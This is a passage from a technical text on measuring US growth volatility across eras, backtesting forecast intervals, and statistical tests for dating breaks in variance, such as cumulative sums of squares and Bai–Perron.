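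Christina Romer argued in *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?* (1986) that prewar data exaggerated volatility and so made the postwar economy look more stable by comparison. She tested this on industrial production. The early indexes included too many raw materials and half-finished goods, whose output swings more than that of finished products. She couldn't repair the old data directly, so she rebuilt the postwar index with the old methods. When both periods were measured in the same crude way, less than half of the apparent stabilisation remained.

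She then turned to gross national product (GNP), an older measure that differs only slightly from GDP in the United States. In *The Prewar Business Cycle Reconsidered*, Romer (1989) estimated how strongly GNP had responded to commodity output in 1909–1928 and 1947–1985, when better data existed for both. She applied that relationship to commodity output for 1869–1908. The resulting series was smoother than the old one and implied much less stabilisation after the war than economists had believed.

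Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon replied in *The Estimation of Prewar GNP Volatility, 1869-1938* (1986) that the stabilisation was real. They added railway freight and construction to the commodity data, and measured volatility as the standard deviation of output around its trend. A ratio of 1 between volatility in 1869–1928 and volatility in 1950–1980 would mean no stabilisation. Their estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.43 to 2.16, depending on the data and methods.

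Balke and Gordon (1989) revised these figures in their published article, *The Estimation of Prewar Gross National Product*. They dropped a Commerce Department series after Romer pointed out that nobody had documented its construction, and added direct measures of transport, communications and building. Their main estimates of the ratio of prewar to postwar volatility ranged from 1.61 to 1.94. On the same basis, the standard series gave about 1.7 and Romer's about 1.25, so even by her figures the prewar economy was roughly a quarter more volatile than the postwar one. Both sides left out the 1930s, whose extreme volatility nobody disputed.

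Balke and Gordon had a good argument against predicting GNP from commodity output alone, because adding transport and construction to their regressions cut the unexplained variance by about three-quarters. They also objected to Romer's use of postwar data to estimate the prewar relationship, because it assumes that the economy's structure stayed the same, which was the point in dispute. But their construction figures before 1915 relied on property assessments from Ohio and on building permits from as few as ten cities. When they replaced those figures with an older series on construction materials, the ratio for 1869–1908 against 1954–1972 fell to about 1.55.

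Nobody can measure prewar volatility very precisely, because careful reconstructions of output differ so much. Output fell by 14% between 1919 and 1921 in the Commerce Department's series, but by only 3% in the series preferred by Balke and Gordon and by Romer.

Ritschl, Sarferaz and Uebele (2016), in *The U.S. business cycle, 1867–2006*, used 52 series that statisticians had compiled in the same way throughout, instead of reconstructed GNP, and extracted their common movement. When they assumed that each series kept the same relationship to the common cycle for 140 years, the postwar economy looked calmer than the economy before 1914. When they let those relationships change gradually, the postwar cycle was about as volatile overall as before 1914, although it was much calmer in the 1960s and during the Great Moderation. Their method can only include activities already recorded in 1867,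 so it leaves out many newer industries. The results still lend some support to Romer on the postwar stabilisation, and they give no reason to doubt the later fall.

### What a splice does to an interval

A spliced series joins figures from different sources end to end. If the earlier source exaggerates the cycle, the variance will drop at the join even if the economy hasn't changed, and a break test will detect that drop just as it would detect a real one.

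This problem could affect the postwar break that Gadea and colleagues found. Two of their tests dated the break to 1946 and 1947, almost exactly when official quarterly GDP data begin. Their historical series also probably derives from a data appendix that Balke and Gordon compiled for a 1986 book. Balke and Gordon wrote that Romer's work had made them wonder whether the appendix's figures before 1909 were too volatile.

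Two facts suggest that part of the fall was real. The years before 1946 include the Depression and two world wars, when growth swung widely on any measure. Volatility also kept falling after the official figures began. Blanchard and Simon's standard deviation was 1.5% for the early 1950s, well above the level of the 1960s. But the ratio of 2.5 between the eras in Gadea and colleagues' data surely reflects both the end of those upheavals and a change in measurement, and probably also some stabilisation of ordinary peacetime cycles.

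The following table shows the forecast interval coverage implied by each of the competing estimates, assuming that forecast errors are normally distributed and shrank in the same proportion as the cycle.

| Series | Prewar ÷ postwar volatility | Postwar coverage of a 90% interval fitted to prewar data |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | about 1.25 | 96% |
| Balke and Gordon, 1986 | 1.43 to 2.16 | 98% to over 99.9% |
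| Balke and Gordon, 1989 | 1.61 to 1.94 | 99% to 99.9% |
| Standard series | about 1.7 | 99.5% |

Even on Romer's figures, prewar data would make postwar intervals too wide. A forecaster of today's GDP can therefore decide to drop or rescale the early figures without settling the dispute. An interval has to match the outcomes that statisticians will publish, and the variance of the published series fell whether the economy or the measurement changed.

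The cause matters more for judging the future. If the stabilisation was real, it could reverse, and the prewar era would then be a guide to how volatile growth might become. If the change came from better statistics, a return to the old volatility is much less likely, because statistical agencies will not go back to estimating the output of shops from the output of mines. The dispute also affects estimates of how often volatility shifts. A forecaster who accepts both falls has seen two lasting changes in variance in 140 years. If the postwar fall was mostly an artefact, the record contains only one clear case, which is very little evidence for estimating when to expect another.

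### Whether low volatility should last

Economists have offered three kinds of explanation for the Great Moderation. The economy may have suffered fewer and smaller shocks, which economists call good luck. Central banks may have become better at controlling inflation and demand. Or the structure of the economy may have changed, for example because firms managed their inventories better or because households could borrow more easily in bad times. If the cause was luck, a forecaster has no reason to expect the calm to continue. Calm that came from better policy should last as long as the policy does, and structural change is probably the hardest of the three to reverse.

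Stock and Watson attributed 10–25% of the fall in volatility to improved policy, 20–30% to smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40–60% to "other, unknown forms of good luck". They warned that all these percentages had many caveats. Structural changes explained neither the timing nor the size of the fall. The largest share is a residual, made up of smaller forecast errors that they couldn't trace to any cause. Calling it luck is a reasonable default, but an unidentified improvement in the structure of the economy would look the same.

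Stock and Watson estimated that shocks common to the G7 countries had become smaller, and that business cycles in the 1980s and 1990s would have been substantially more volatile if those shocks had stayed as large as in the 1960s and 1970s. Van Dijk and colleagues doubted that monetary policy was the main cause of the fall in volatility, because volatility changed abruptly at similar times across countries in some series but not in others.

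Blanchard and Simon were more optimistic. They found that output volatility moved closely with inflation volatility, across countries and over time, which suggests that stable inflation might help keep growth stable. They also traced the decline to steadier consumption and investment, and to inventories that had begun to offset swings in sales. But they acknowledged that these were only proximate causes, and that common shocks such as those of the 1970s could have driven both output and inflation.

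The postwar fall in volatility has a stronger structural explanation than the fall of 1984. Gadea and colleagues list the shrinking role of agriculture, a more developed financial system and the use of government policy to counter recessions. Farming is unlikely to regain its old share of the economy, so at least some of the postwar stabilisation should last. There is no similar reason to expect the fall of 1984 to last, so a forecaster who relies on data since then should treat a return to the volatility of 1946–1984 as a real possibility.

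### The financial crisis and the pandemic

In 2013, Hakkio left open whether the financial crisis had ended the Great Moderation. Gadea and colleagues, with data to mid-2014, concluded that it had not. They fitted a model in which the economy could move back and forth between high, medium and low variance. In their estimates, the economy switched from low to medium variance, the level typical of 1950–1984, at some point between the third quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2009, and later returned to low variance.

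Their break tests are weaker evidence on this point. If they used the same settings for the variance as for the mean, one of the tests could not place a break in the last 15% of the record, which begins in about 1993. They also cite their earlier work, which found that the statistical evidence for the Great Moderation would have survived even if the recession and recovery had lasted fifteen years or more. That may show how well established the low-volatility regime was, but it also shows that such a test would be of little use to someone issuing forecast intervals during those fifteen years. They note that other economists date the end of the Great Moderation to the start of the crisis.

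The pandemic was a far larger shock. In the official accounts, American GDP fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 8% in the third. Both changes are close to the most extreme quarterly changes of 1875–1946.

Two such quarters can greatly increase a measured standard deviation. Suppose they come at the end of a thirty-year record in which growth averaged 0.66% a quarter with a standard deviation of 0.60, as in 1984–2014. The standard deviation rises to about 1.2, its level between 1946 and 1984. In a five-year window it would reach about 2.6, not far below the prewar figure. Every other quarter is as calm as before, but a forecaster who relied only on the thirty-year figure would conclude that the Great Moderation had been reversed, and would double the width of every interval.

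Growth quickly settled down again, staying between roughly −0.3% and 1.2% a quarter from 2022 to 2024, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The standard error of that estimate is about 20% of its value, so twelve quarters are too few to establish a lasting level of volatility, but there is no sign of a return to the volatility of the 1970s. In ordinary quarters, the low volatility of the Great Moderation seems to have continued after both shocks.

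The pandemic has less effect on annual figures, because a fall of 8% followed by a rise of 8% leaves output only about 0.6% lower. Even so, the Federal Reserve bases its range of ±1.7 points for the current year on forecast errors from 2006 to 2025, a period that combines long calm stretches with two severe disruptions. If the calm of 2022–2024 has continued, that range is probably too wide for a typical year, but it would still be too narrow for another year like 2008 or 2020.

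## Checking past intervals against outcomes, era by era

Intervals can have the right coverage on average even if their coverage is wrong in every era, so a check on past intervals should first divide the record into eras. The evaluator should choose the boundaries before looking at the misses, for instance by using the 1946 and 1984 breaks that economists found in the growth data. Anyone who picks the boundaries afterwards can usually find a stretch of years in which the intervals look bad.

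Each era then needs separate counts of the outcomes below and above the interval. In forty quarters, a calibrated 90% interval should have about two of each. The split helps to distinguish a misplaced interval from one that is too narrow. If the interval is centred correctly, each miss is equally likely to fall on either side. Five misses would then all fall on the same side 6% of the time, and six would 3% of the time, so a record with fewer than six misses is weak evidence about whether the interval is misplaced.

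### Testing the count

If the intervals are calibrated and the misses are independent, the number of misses x in T forecasts follows a binomial distribution:

P(x) = [T! / (x! (T − x)!)] × α^x × (1 − α)^(T − x)

where α is the stated miss rate, or 0.1 for a 90% interval. The evaluator rejects the interval if the count is one that a calibrated interval would rarely produce. Testing at the 5% level means accepting at most a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated interval, split between counts that are too low and counts that are too high. For forty forecasts, the evaluator rejects at 0 misses or at 9 or more. Testing three eras this way gives up to a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so each era needs a stricter level, of about 1.7%.

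Paul Kupiec, an economist who studied banks' risk models, proposed a similar test in 1995. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives its formula, which in the present notation is

LR = 2 ln[ ((1 − a)/(1 − α))^(T − x) × (a/α)^x ]

where a = x/T is the observed miss rate. LR is zero if the observed and stated rates agree, and it grows as they diverge. In a long record, a calibrated interval gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Eight misses in forty give 3.6 and nine give 5.3.

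An interval that is much too wide may have no misses at all, and Campbell points out that Kupiec's statistic is then undefined, because it requires the logarithm of zero. An evaluator can get round this by treating 0 × ln 0 as zero, but LR then passes 3.84 after only 19 straight hits, a run that a calibrated 90% interval produces 14% of the time. Campbell suggests a statistic that works with any count:

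z = √T × (a − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Values beyond ±1.96 reject at the 5% level. For short records, the exact binomial probabilities are safer than either approximation.

Clark's simulated forecasts cover about 95 quarters, so the standard error of coverage for his 70% intervals is about 4.7 percentage points. Even the expanding window's best result one quarter ahead, 84%, is about three standard errors above 70%, while the rolling window's best, 74%, is less than one standard error above it.

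### How little a short record shows

If a 90% interval is correct, the chance that 29 outcomes in a row fall inside it is 4.7% (0.9^29). An evaluator testing only whether the interval is too wide therefore needs 29 quarters, just over seven years, without a miss to reject it at the 5% level. A test for errors in both directions needs nine years without a miss.

The table shows how often the binomial test would detect a wrong 90% interval if errors are normal and independent.

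| Outcomes | Misses that lead to rejection | True volatility ÷ assumed = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (5 years) | 6 or more | 0% | 0% | 48% | 89% |
| 40 (10 years) | 0, or 9 or more | 96% | 32% | 80% | over 99% |
| 80 (20 years) | 2 or fewer, or 15 or more | over 99% | 60% | 97% | over 99% |

After five years, no count of misses can show that an interval is too wide, because even a calibrated interval has a 12% chance of no misses in 20 forecasts. After ten years, the test will nearly always detect that volatility has halved or doubled. But it detects an interval that is a third too wide only if there are no misses, which happens about one time in three.

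Banks have much more data but measure rarer events. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose losses exceed its stated limit on 3% of days instead of 1%. A year of daily data gives a 65% chance of detecting the fault, and two years give about 90%. A forecaster of quarterly growth would need 64 years to collect as many outcomes as a bank collects in one.

Many growth forecasts cover a whole year but come out every quarter, which makes the record even less informative than it looks. Consecutive forecasts share three of their four quarters, so one very bad quarter can cause four misses. If quarterly surprises are independent and normal, the errors of forecasts one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For misses of a 90% interval, the correlations work out at about 0.38, 0.16 and 0.04. The variance of the miss count is then larger than the binomial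 formula implies by a factor of

1 + 2 × (0.38 + 0.16 + 0.04) ≈ 2.2

Eighty overlapping forecasts therefore provide about as much information on coverage as 37 independent ones. The evaluator can avoid the overlap by splitting the forecasts into four sets, each with one forecast a year, and testing each set at the 1.25% level. But twenty years of data give only 20 forecasts per set, too few for the test to reject the intervals even if every outcome falls inside them.

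### Whether misses cluster

Misses should also be unpredictable. If one miss makes another more likely, the interval should have widened after the first. Christoffersen proposed comparing the miss rate in periods that follow a miss with the rate in periods that follow a hit. Call these rates m and h, and let π be the overall miss rate. The likelihood L is the probability of the observed sequence of hits and misses at given miss rates. The test statistic is

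LR_ind = 2 × [ln L(h, m) − ln L(π)]

with the same threshold of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's LR gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a threshold of 5.99.

Suppose that, in a record of 80 quarters, 8 follow a miss and 72 follow a hit. Three of the 8 are misses, as are 5 of the 72. The overall miss rate is 10%, so Kupiec's LR is zero, but LR_ind is 5.1 and the test rejects independence. The joint statistic is also 5.1, which is below the critical value of 5.99, so the joint test does not reject the interval. If two misses followed another miss instead of three, with the same total, LR_ind would be 1.7 and the test would not reject independence, so the result can depend on a single quarter in a record of this length.

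This test is poorly suited to changes in variance that last for decades. In the earlier example, where a calm and a turbulent era share a single interval width, a miss is about twice as likely after a miss as after a hit (roughly 18% against 9%). An evaluator would need more than a century of quarterly data for an even chance of detecting that difference. Comparing the eras directly works much better. If the true miss rates were equal, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of a split as uneven as 8 misses in forty quarters of the turbulent era and none in the calm one.

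*Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) presents tests based on the time between misses. For a calibrated 90% interval, the average gap is ten periods, and the chance of a miss does not depend on the time since the last one. Unmodelled changes in volatility produce too many very short gaps and too many very long ones. In the two-era example, the average gap is about five quarters in the turbulent era and more than a hundred in the calm one. In simulations of daily bank risk, these tests detected clustering better than Christoffersen's original test in many realistic settings. Quarterly growth still provides little data for them, since twenty years should contain only about eight misses.

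### Where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution

Counting misses discards a lot of information, because an outcome in the middle of the interval counts the same as one just inside the edge. If the forecaster supplied a density forecast, the evaluator can use the probability integral transform, or PIT:

PIT = F(y)

where y is the outcome and F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no higher than y. For a normal forecast with a mean of 1.8% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, growth of 0.3% has a PIT of 0.16. Outcomes outside the 90% interval have a PIT below 0.05 or above 0.95.

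If the density forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the PITs fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A U-shaped histogram of PITs means the forecast distributions are too narrow, since too many outcomes fall in their tails, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). If volatility has halved and the forecaster has not adjusted, the middle fifth of the range will contain 39% of the PITs and each outer fifth only about 5%.

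Probability integral transforms (PITs) make excess width much easier to detect. The evaluator converts each PIT back into a standard normal value, which for a normal forecast is the error divided by the assumed standard deviation. The squares of these values should average 1. If volatility has halved, a test of that average on 20 quarterly outcomes has about a 99% chance of detecting the change, while a count of misses has almost none. If volatility has fallen by a quarter, the test's chance is about 35%.

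However, those figures assume normal errors. With fat tails, the average square varies more from one sample to the next, so the test rejects calibrated forecasts too often. One crisis quarter could also raise the average enough to hide years of intervals that were too wide. An evaluator should also look at the histogram, where a single extreme quarter adds only one outcome to an end bin.

### The interval score

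To compare two methods, an evaluator can use the interval score. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the general formula is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

At most one of the two penalties applies. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. The Australian interval, from −0.75% to 4.25%, scores 5 if growth falls inside it and 15 if growth is −1.25%. A narrower interval, from 0% to 3.6%, scores 3.6 if growth falls inside it, but 28.6 if growth is −1.25%.

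The score is proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected score by stating what they believe to be the 5th and 95th percentiles. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gave a range of −50% to 50% in nine years out of ten, would have an average score of at least 90.

Bracher and colleagues compared two models that forecast influenza in the United States one week ahead during the 2016–2017 season. Their 80% intervals had similar average widths. One model's intervals contained 88% of outcomes and the other's contained all of them, so the first model's coverage was closer to the nominal 80%. The second model still scored better, because its intervals were no wider and it had no penalties for outcomes outside them.

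Scores from different eras are not directly comparable. With normal errors, the best possible average score for a 90% interval is about 4.1 times the standard deviation of the error. Suppose a forecaster predicted average growth in each of the three eras that Gadea and colleagues identified, using intervals of exactly the right width. The average score would be about 12 before 1946, 4.9 from 1946 to 1984 and 2.5 afterwards, although the forecaster's skill had not changed. Volatile years also dominate an average over the whole record. An evaluator should therefore compare methods on the same outcomes within each era, and report width and penalties separately to show why one method did better.

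### Growth-at-risk from 1895 to 2016

Few studies have checked growth intervals over a period long enough to include both the postwar stabilisation and the Great Moderation. One that did comes from research on growth-at-risk, which Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2022) define as the fifth percentile of growth given current conditions. They found that financial conditions affect this percentile more than they affect the median. Estimating the 95th percentile as well gives a 90% interval.

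The older method estimates percentiles by quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates average growth for given conditions, while a quantile regression for the 5th percentile fits a line that about 5% of the outcomes fall below. The forecaster fits separate lines for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, using current growth and a measure of financial stress as predictors. The forecaster then fits a skewed-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with adjustable asymmetry and tail thickness, to the four estimates to produce a full density forecast.

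Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, showed that these two steps contradict each other. If the percentiles are straight-line functions of the predictors, the thickness of the tails must be the same in all conditions, but the second step lets it vary. The contradiction matters most for extreme outcomes, the main concern of growth-at-risk.

Their alternative models each tail directly. Beyond a threshold, the probability of a more extreme outcome falls as a power of its distance from median growth. The exponent v depends on current conditions, and a small v means a fat tail. If the upper threshold lies a distance d above the median, and current conditions imply a probability p of passing it, the 95th percentile lies above the median by

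d × (0.05/p)^(−1/v)

With d = 4 points, p = 10% and v = 3, the distance is 5.0 points. If p rises to 20%, the distance grows to 6.3 points. The forecaster estimates p mainly from past quarters with similar conditions, and v from the outcomes beyond the threshold.

Adrian and colleagues tested both methods on a dataset that Gächter, Hasler and Huber (2025) had assembled for *A tale of two tails*. The dataset runs from 1893 to 2016 and includes an index of financial stress derived from newspapers. For each of 488 quarters from 1895 onwards, Adrian and colleagues estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles of growth over the next year, using only data from earlier quarters. Nobody published quarterly GDP in 1895, so this was not a real-time test. The first forecasts also relied on only two years of data.

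| | Older method | Newer method | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in 488 quarters | 27 | 48 | about 49 |
| Coverage | 94.5% | 90.2% | 90% |

The newer method's total number of misses is almost exactly right. The number in each tail is less certain, because the paper's text and table contradict each other. The text says growth was above the older method's range 16 times and below it 11 times, while the table reverses these counts. The text and table also disagree about which of the newer method's tails had 26 misses and which had 22. The totals are unaffected, but they can't be used to tell whether either method was better at predicting slumps or booms.

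If the forecasts were independent, 27 misses would be 3.3 standard errors below the expected number. Using the factor of 2.2 to allow for overlap between forecasts reduces the gap to about 2.2 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that the older method's intervals were too wide on average, though persistent swings in volatility would weaken that evidence further.

Both totals pool the whole period. For the postwar years, Adrian and colleagues rely on a chart in which the older method's range is about as wide after 1945 as before, while the newer method's range narrows. They note that after 1970 growth rarely, if ever, fell outside the older method's range. If it never did, all 27 misses occurred in the first 300 quarters, a miss rate of 9%. The older method's range would then have been close to calibrated for those 75 years and far too wide for the next 47. The newer method's 48 misses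 may also be too many in one era and too few in another, and only separate counts for each era could rule that out.

A narrower range can also be a mistake. For the year after the crash of 1929, the older method gave a range of −6.4% to 6.8% and the newer one −2.5% to 0.9%, which Adrian and colleagues considered more plausible. But the Great Depression followed, and output was about 8.5% lower in 1930 than in 1929, according to the official accounts. The older range has the better interval score for any fall of more than 3%. One forecast is weak evidence about a method, but a count of misses ignores how far growth fell below the range. Average interval scores for each era would show whether the newer method's narrower ranges made up for the occasional large miss.

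The theory behind the newer method assumes the data are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that the American data appear to contain breaks, and suggest adding regime changes to the model. As it stands, the method has no explicit way to discard the prewar years. Its ranges presumably narrowed after 1945 because growth and financial stress were closer to the levels that had preceded earlier calm years.

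### Testing whether calibration has changed

Dividing the record at known dates works only if the evaluator has good reason to choose those dates. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, also tested for a change in calibration at an unknown date. They used American data from 1959 to 2010, estimated each model on a rolling window of 40 quarters, and assumed normal errors. Thirty-one models each combined past values of the target variable with one other predictor, such as an interest rate. Others pooled many predictors or averaged the density forecasts of the simpler models.

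Rossi and Sekhposyan first checked whether the PITs were evenly spread. For output growth one quarter ahead, the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, rejected 18 of the 31 single-predictor models. A test of whether the converted PITs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 rejected 29. For growth over a year, the first test rejected two models and the second rejected none. They concluded that the normal distribution suits one-year forecasts better than one-quarter forecasts. The one-year tests' lower power may also explain part of the difference, because they split the overlapping annual forecasts into four sets of about 40 and applied a stricter threshold to each.

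A simple average of the 31 density forecasts did best for output growth. It passed every test at the one-year horizon, and failed only a test for skewness and fat tails at the one-quarter horizon. For two of the more elaborate models, too many outcomes fell in the middle of the forecast distributions, a sign that the intervals were too wide. Inflation forecasts were generally worse calibrated than output forecasts.

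Rossi and Sekhposyan tested whether the average PIT or the average squared PIT shifted over time. Their test tries every possible break date within the central part of the record and takes the strongest result, so it needs a higher threshold than a test at a known date. For output growth one quarter ahead, only two of the 31 single-predictor models showed a significant shift, both in 1985, which they linked to the Great Moderation. For growth over a year, the average squared PIT shifted in 16 of the 31 models.

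The small number of shifts at the one-quarter horizon is weaker evidence of stable calibration than it appears. If volatility halves and the forecaster doesn't adjust, the average squared PIT falls only from 0.33 to 0.28, which is hard to distinguish from noise even with 80 quarters on each side of the break. The average squared distance of the PIT from 0.5 falls proportionally much more, from 0.083 to 0.032, so it would reveal the same change easily. Rossi and Sekhposyan recommended a different test, which they had designed for whole distributions. An evaluator mainly worried about interval width can get most of that test's benefit by testing for a shift in the PITs' distance from 0.5.

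## Testing for a break in variance and dating it

Comparing eras is straightforward if the date that separates them is known. Researchers usually have to infer it from the data, by trying every possible date and choosing the one at which the variance seems to change most. This search requires a higher threshold for concluding that the variance changed, because even if it never did, some date will separate a calmer stretch from a rougher one.

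### Why the mean comes first

A test for a change in variance can give a false result if it uses the wrong mean. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 1 point throughout, but averages 2% for 100 quarters and 0% for the next 20. An economist who subtracts the overall average of 1.67% will measure a standard deviation of 1.05 points in the first period and 1.94 in the second. A standard variance test would report a break, although only the mean changed.

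A common remedy is to test for breaks in the mean, allow for any found, and then test the variance of the residuals, the part of growth the model does not explain. Perron, Yamamoto and Zhou (2020) objected in *Testing jointly for structural changes in the error variance and coefficients* that a change in variance can badly distort the initial test for breaks in the mean.

One solution is to correct the critical values of the mean test. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend the wild bootstrap for this. The economist fits a model without a break, multiplies each residual by a random +1 or −1, and adds the results to the model's fitted values. This creates an artificial series with no break in the mean but with the same calm and volatile periods as the real one. The economist repeats this 400 or 1,000 times, computes the test statistic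 each time, and uses the 95th percentile as the 5% critical value.

Perron and colleagues instead test for both kinds of break together. If there may be one break in the mean and one in the variance, they fit three models, in which the mean changes first, the variance changes first, or both change at once, and keep the best fit. If only the variance can change, their statistic for a candidate date is

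LR = T ln s² − T₁ ln s₁² − T₂ ln s₂²

where s² is the variance of all T observations, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the T₁ observations before the date and the T₂ after it. The test uses the date with the largest LR. With normal errors, and a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, the 5% threshold is about 8.6. For a date fixed in advance it would be 3.84.

### The cumulative sum of squares

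Inclán and Tiao (1994), in *Use of Cumulative Sums of Squares for Retrospective Detection of Changes*, proposed a simpler test that became popular in finance. The economist subtracts the mean and squares each error. Let C_k be the sum of the first k squares and C_T the sum of all T. If the variance is constant, the first half of the record should contribute about half of the total, and so on for any other fraction. The test measures the departure from this pattern:

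D_k = C_k / C_T − k/T

IT = the largest value of √(T/2) × |D_k| over all k

If the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, √(T/2) × D_k behaves in a long record like a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. Such a path has a 5% chance of ever straying more than 1.358 from zero, so 1.358 is the 5% critical value. If IT exceeds this value, the estimated break is at the k where |D_k| is largest. A positive D_k there means that the variance fell.

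Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for 40 quarters and 0.5 afterwards. Twelve quarters after the break, the expected sum of squares is 40 from before it and 3 from after it. The first 40 quarters make up 77% of the record and contribute 93% of the squares, which gives a statistic of only 0.82. After 24 quarters the sums are 40 and 6, and

√(64/2) × (40/46 − 40/64) = 1.38

The statistic first passes 1.358 in this quarter, six years after the break. In real data, chance could move the crossing several quarters earlier or later. If volatility had doubled instead, the statistic would have passed 1.358 after only 8 quarters, because large errors change a sum of squares much faster than small ones.

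To find several breaks, Inclán and Tiao split the series at the first break and test each part separately, repeating this until they find no more. They then retest each break using only the data between its neighbouring breaks, and drop any that no longer pass. According to *ICSS* (Köstlmeier, 2021), the documentation for a program that runs this procedure, the results are comparable to those of slower methods for series of about 200 observations or more, which is fifty years of quarterly growth data.

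### False breaks from fat tails and clustering

The critical value of 1.358 is correct only if the errors are normal and independent. With fat tails, a few huge squares can make C_k jump, much as a change in variance would. Sansó, Carrion and Aragó (2004), in *Testing for changes in the unconditional variance of financial time series*, corrected for this with a statistic known as κ₁:

κ₁ = the largest value of |C_k − (k/T) × C_T| / √(T × (m₄ − s⁴))

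Here m₄ is the average fourth power of the errors and s² is their average square. For normal errors, κ₁ equals IT. In general, κ₁ equals IT × √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the kurtosis, so fatter tails make κ₁ smaller relative to IT.

This relationship also implies that, in long records with a constant variance, the uncorrected test falsely reports a break about 17% of the time if kurtosis is 4. The rate is about 56% if kurtosis is 6.9, as it was for American growth in 1984–2014.

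Large errors often cluster for a few quarters even if the long-run variance is constant, which can also produce false breaks in a test that assumes independence. Sansó and colleagues' other statistic, κ₂, replaces m₄ − s⁴ with a larger quantity that includes the covariances between squared errors in nearby quarters. If neighbouring squares have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically with distance, κ₁ gives a false break about 27% of the time, while κ₂ keeps the rate near 5% in a long record. Sansó and colleagues reexamined stock market data from an earlier study and concluded that the breaks it had reported were spurious.

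The corrections make real breaks slower to detect. In the worked example, κ₁ passes its critical value after 32 quarters instead of 24. If volatility doubles, it takes 19 quarters instead of 8, because the first large errors after the break look like draws from a fat-tailed distribution.

The two extreme pandemic quarters of 2020 show both the value of the correction and its main weakness. One example has 120 quarters with a standard deviation of 0.60 points, then one quarter of −8%, one of +8% and 12 more calm ones. IT is about 5.3, which would suggest a lasting break in 2020, while κ₁ is about 1.26, which correctly indicates no break. A second example has 124 quarters with a standard deviation of 1.18 points, as before 1984, and 168 with one of 0.60. Including the pandemic quarters lowers κ₁ from about 3.0, which clearly indicates the break, to 1.1, and the test then misses it. An economist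 whose data include 2020 should therefore also run the test without those two quarters.

Even the corrected tests assume that the average fourth power of the errors is finite. Carrion-i-Silvestre and Sansó (2023), in *Generalized Extreme Value Approximation to the CUMSUMQ Test for Constant Unconditional Variance*, first estimate how quickly the tails of the error distribution thin out, then choose a critical value to suit those tails and the sample size. In their simulations, ignoring the tails produced somewhat too many false breaks in samples of 100 or fewer. For about a third of the 80 exchange rates they studied, the variance appeared infinite, in which case testing whether it is constant makes no sense.

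### Testing the absolute errors

Absolute errors are less sensitive to outliers than squared errors. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, then √(π/2) × |e| has mean σ, so a break in volatility is a break in the mean of this series.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron devised a method for finding several breaks in a mean, which economists often apply to absolute errors. For a given number of breaks, a computer compares all permitted sets of dates. It calculates the average absolute error in each segment and picks the dates that leave the smallest squared deviations from those averages. For one break, the test statistic is

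F = (a₁ − a₂)² / [v × (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the averages on either side of the date and v is the variance of the absolute errors around them. If the largest F is high enough, the economist tests for two breaks against one, then three against two, and so on. Every extra test adds a chance of error, so Boldea and Hall suggest testing at the 1% level when allowing for up to five breaks.

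In the worked example, F passes 8.6 after 23 quarters, almost the same delay as with the Inclán–Tiao test. Calculating v separately on each side of the break would cut the delay to 10 quarters. That gain is partly illusory, since Boldea and Hall warn that estimating the variance as if the break were real leads to too many rejections in small samples. Perron and colleagues call testing absolute residuals "rather ad hoc" because it ignores possible changes in the mean.

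McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, addressed part of this problem by estimating the mean and the volatility together:

growth in quarter t = μ + φ × growth in quarter t − 1 + e

√(π/2) × |e| = α₁ before the break, α₂ after it, plus noise

For each date in the central 70% of the record, they tested whether α₁ equals α₂. They summarised the results using the largest statistic, the simple average, and an exponential average that gives more weight to high values. They took the date with the largest statistic as the estimated break. All three measures rejected a constant variance in quarterly growth from 1953 to 1999, and the estimated break was in early 1984.

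They then ran the same tests on μ and φ and found no break, with a p-value of 0.55 for the largest statistic, so a shift in the mean is unlikely to have produced the break in variance. They also found no further breaks before or after 1984, which counts against the idea that the economy had merely calmed down after an unusually volatile decade.

### Bayesian and Markov-switching methods

A Bayesian change-point model gives a probability for every possible break date. The economist chooses prior probabilities, multiplies each by the likelihood of the data given a break at that date, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the economist also includes the possibility of no break, the same calculation tests whether a break occurred.

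Suppose the economist knows that the standard deviation is either 1 point or 0.5. An error of size e then multiplies the odds in favour of the calm regime by

2 × exp(−1.5e²)

An error of zero doubles the odds that the economy is in the calm regime, which is the most a single quarter can raise them. An error of 2 points divides those odds by about 200. Starting from even odds, it typically takes about 15 calm quarters to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the calm regime, and about 6 volatile quarters to reach 100 to 1 against it.

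A Markov-switching model treats the regime as a hidden state that can change each quarter with some probability. Chang-Jin Kim and Charles Nelson used a Bayesian version in 1999, in one of the first published articles to identify the 1984 break. In their model, growth could switch repeatedly between expansion and recession, but the structural change could happen only once. This let them estimate the date of a lasting break while allowing for the business cycle.

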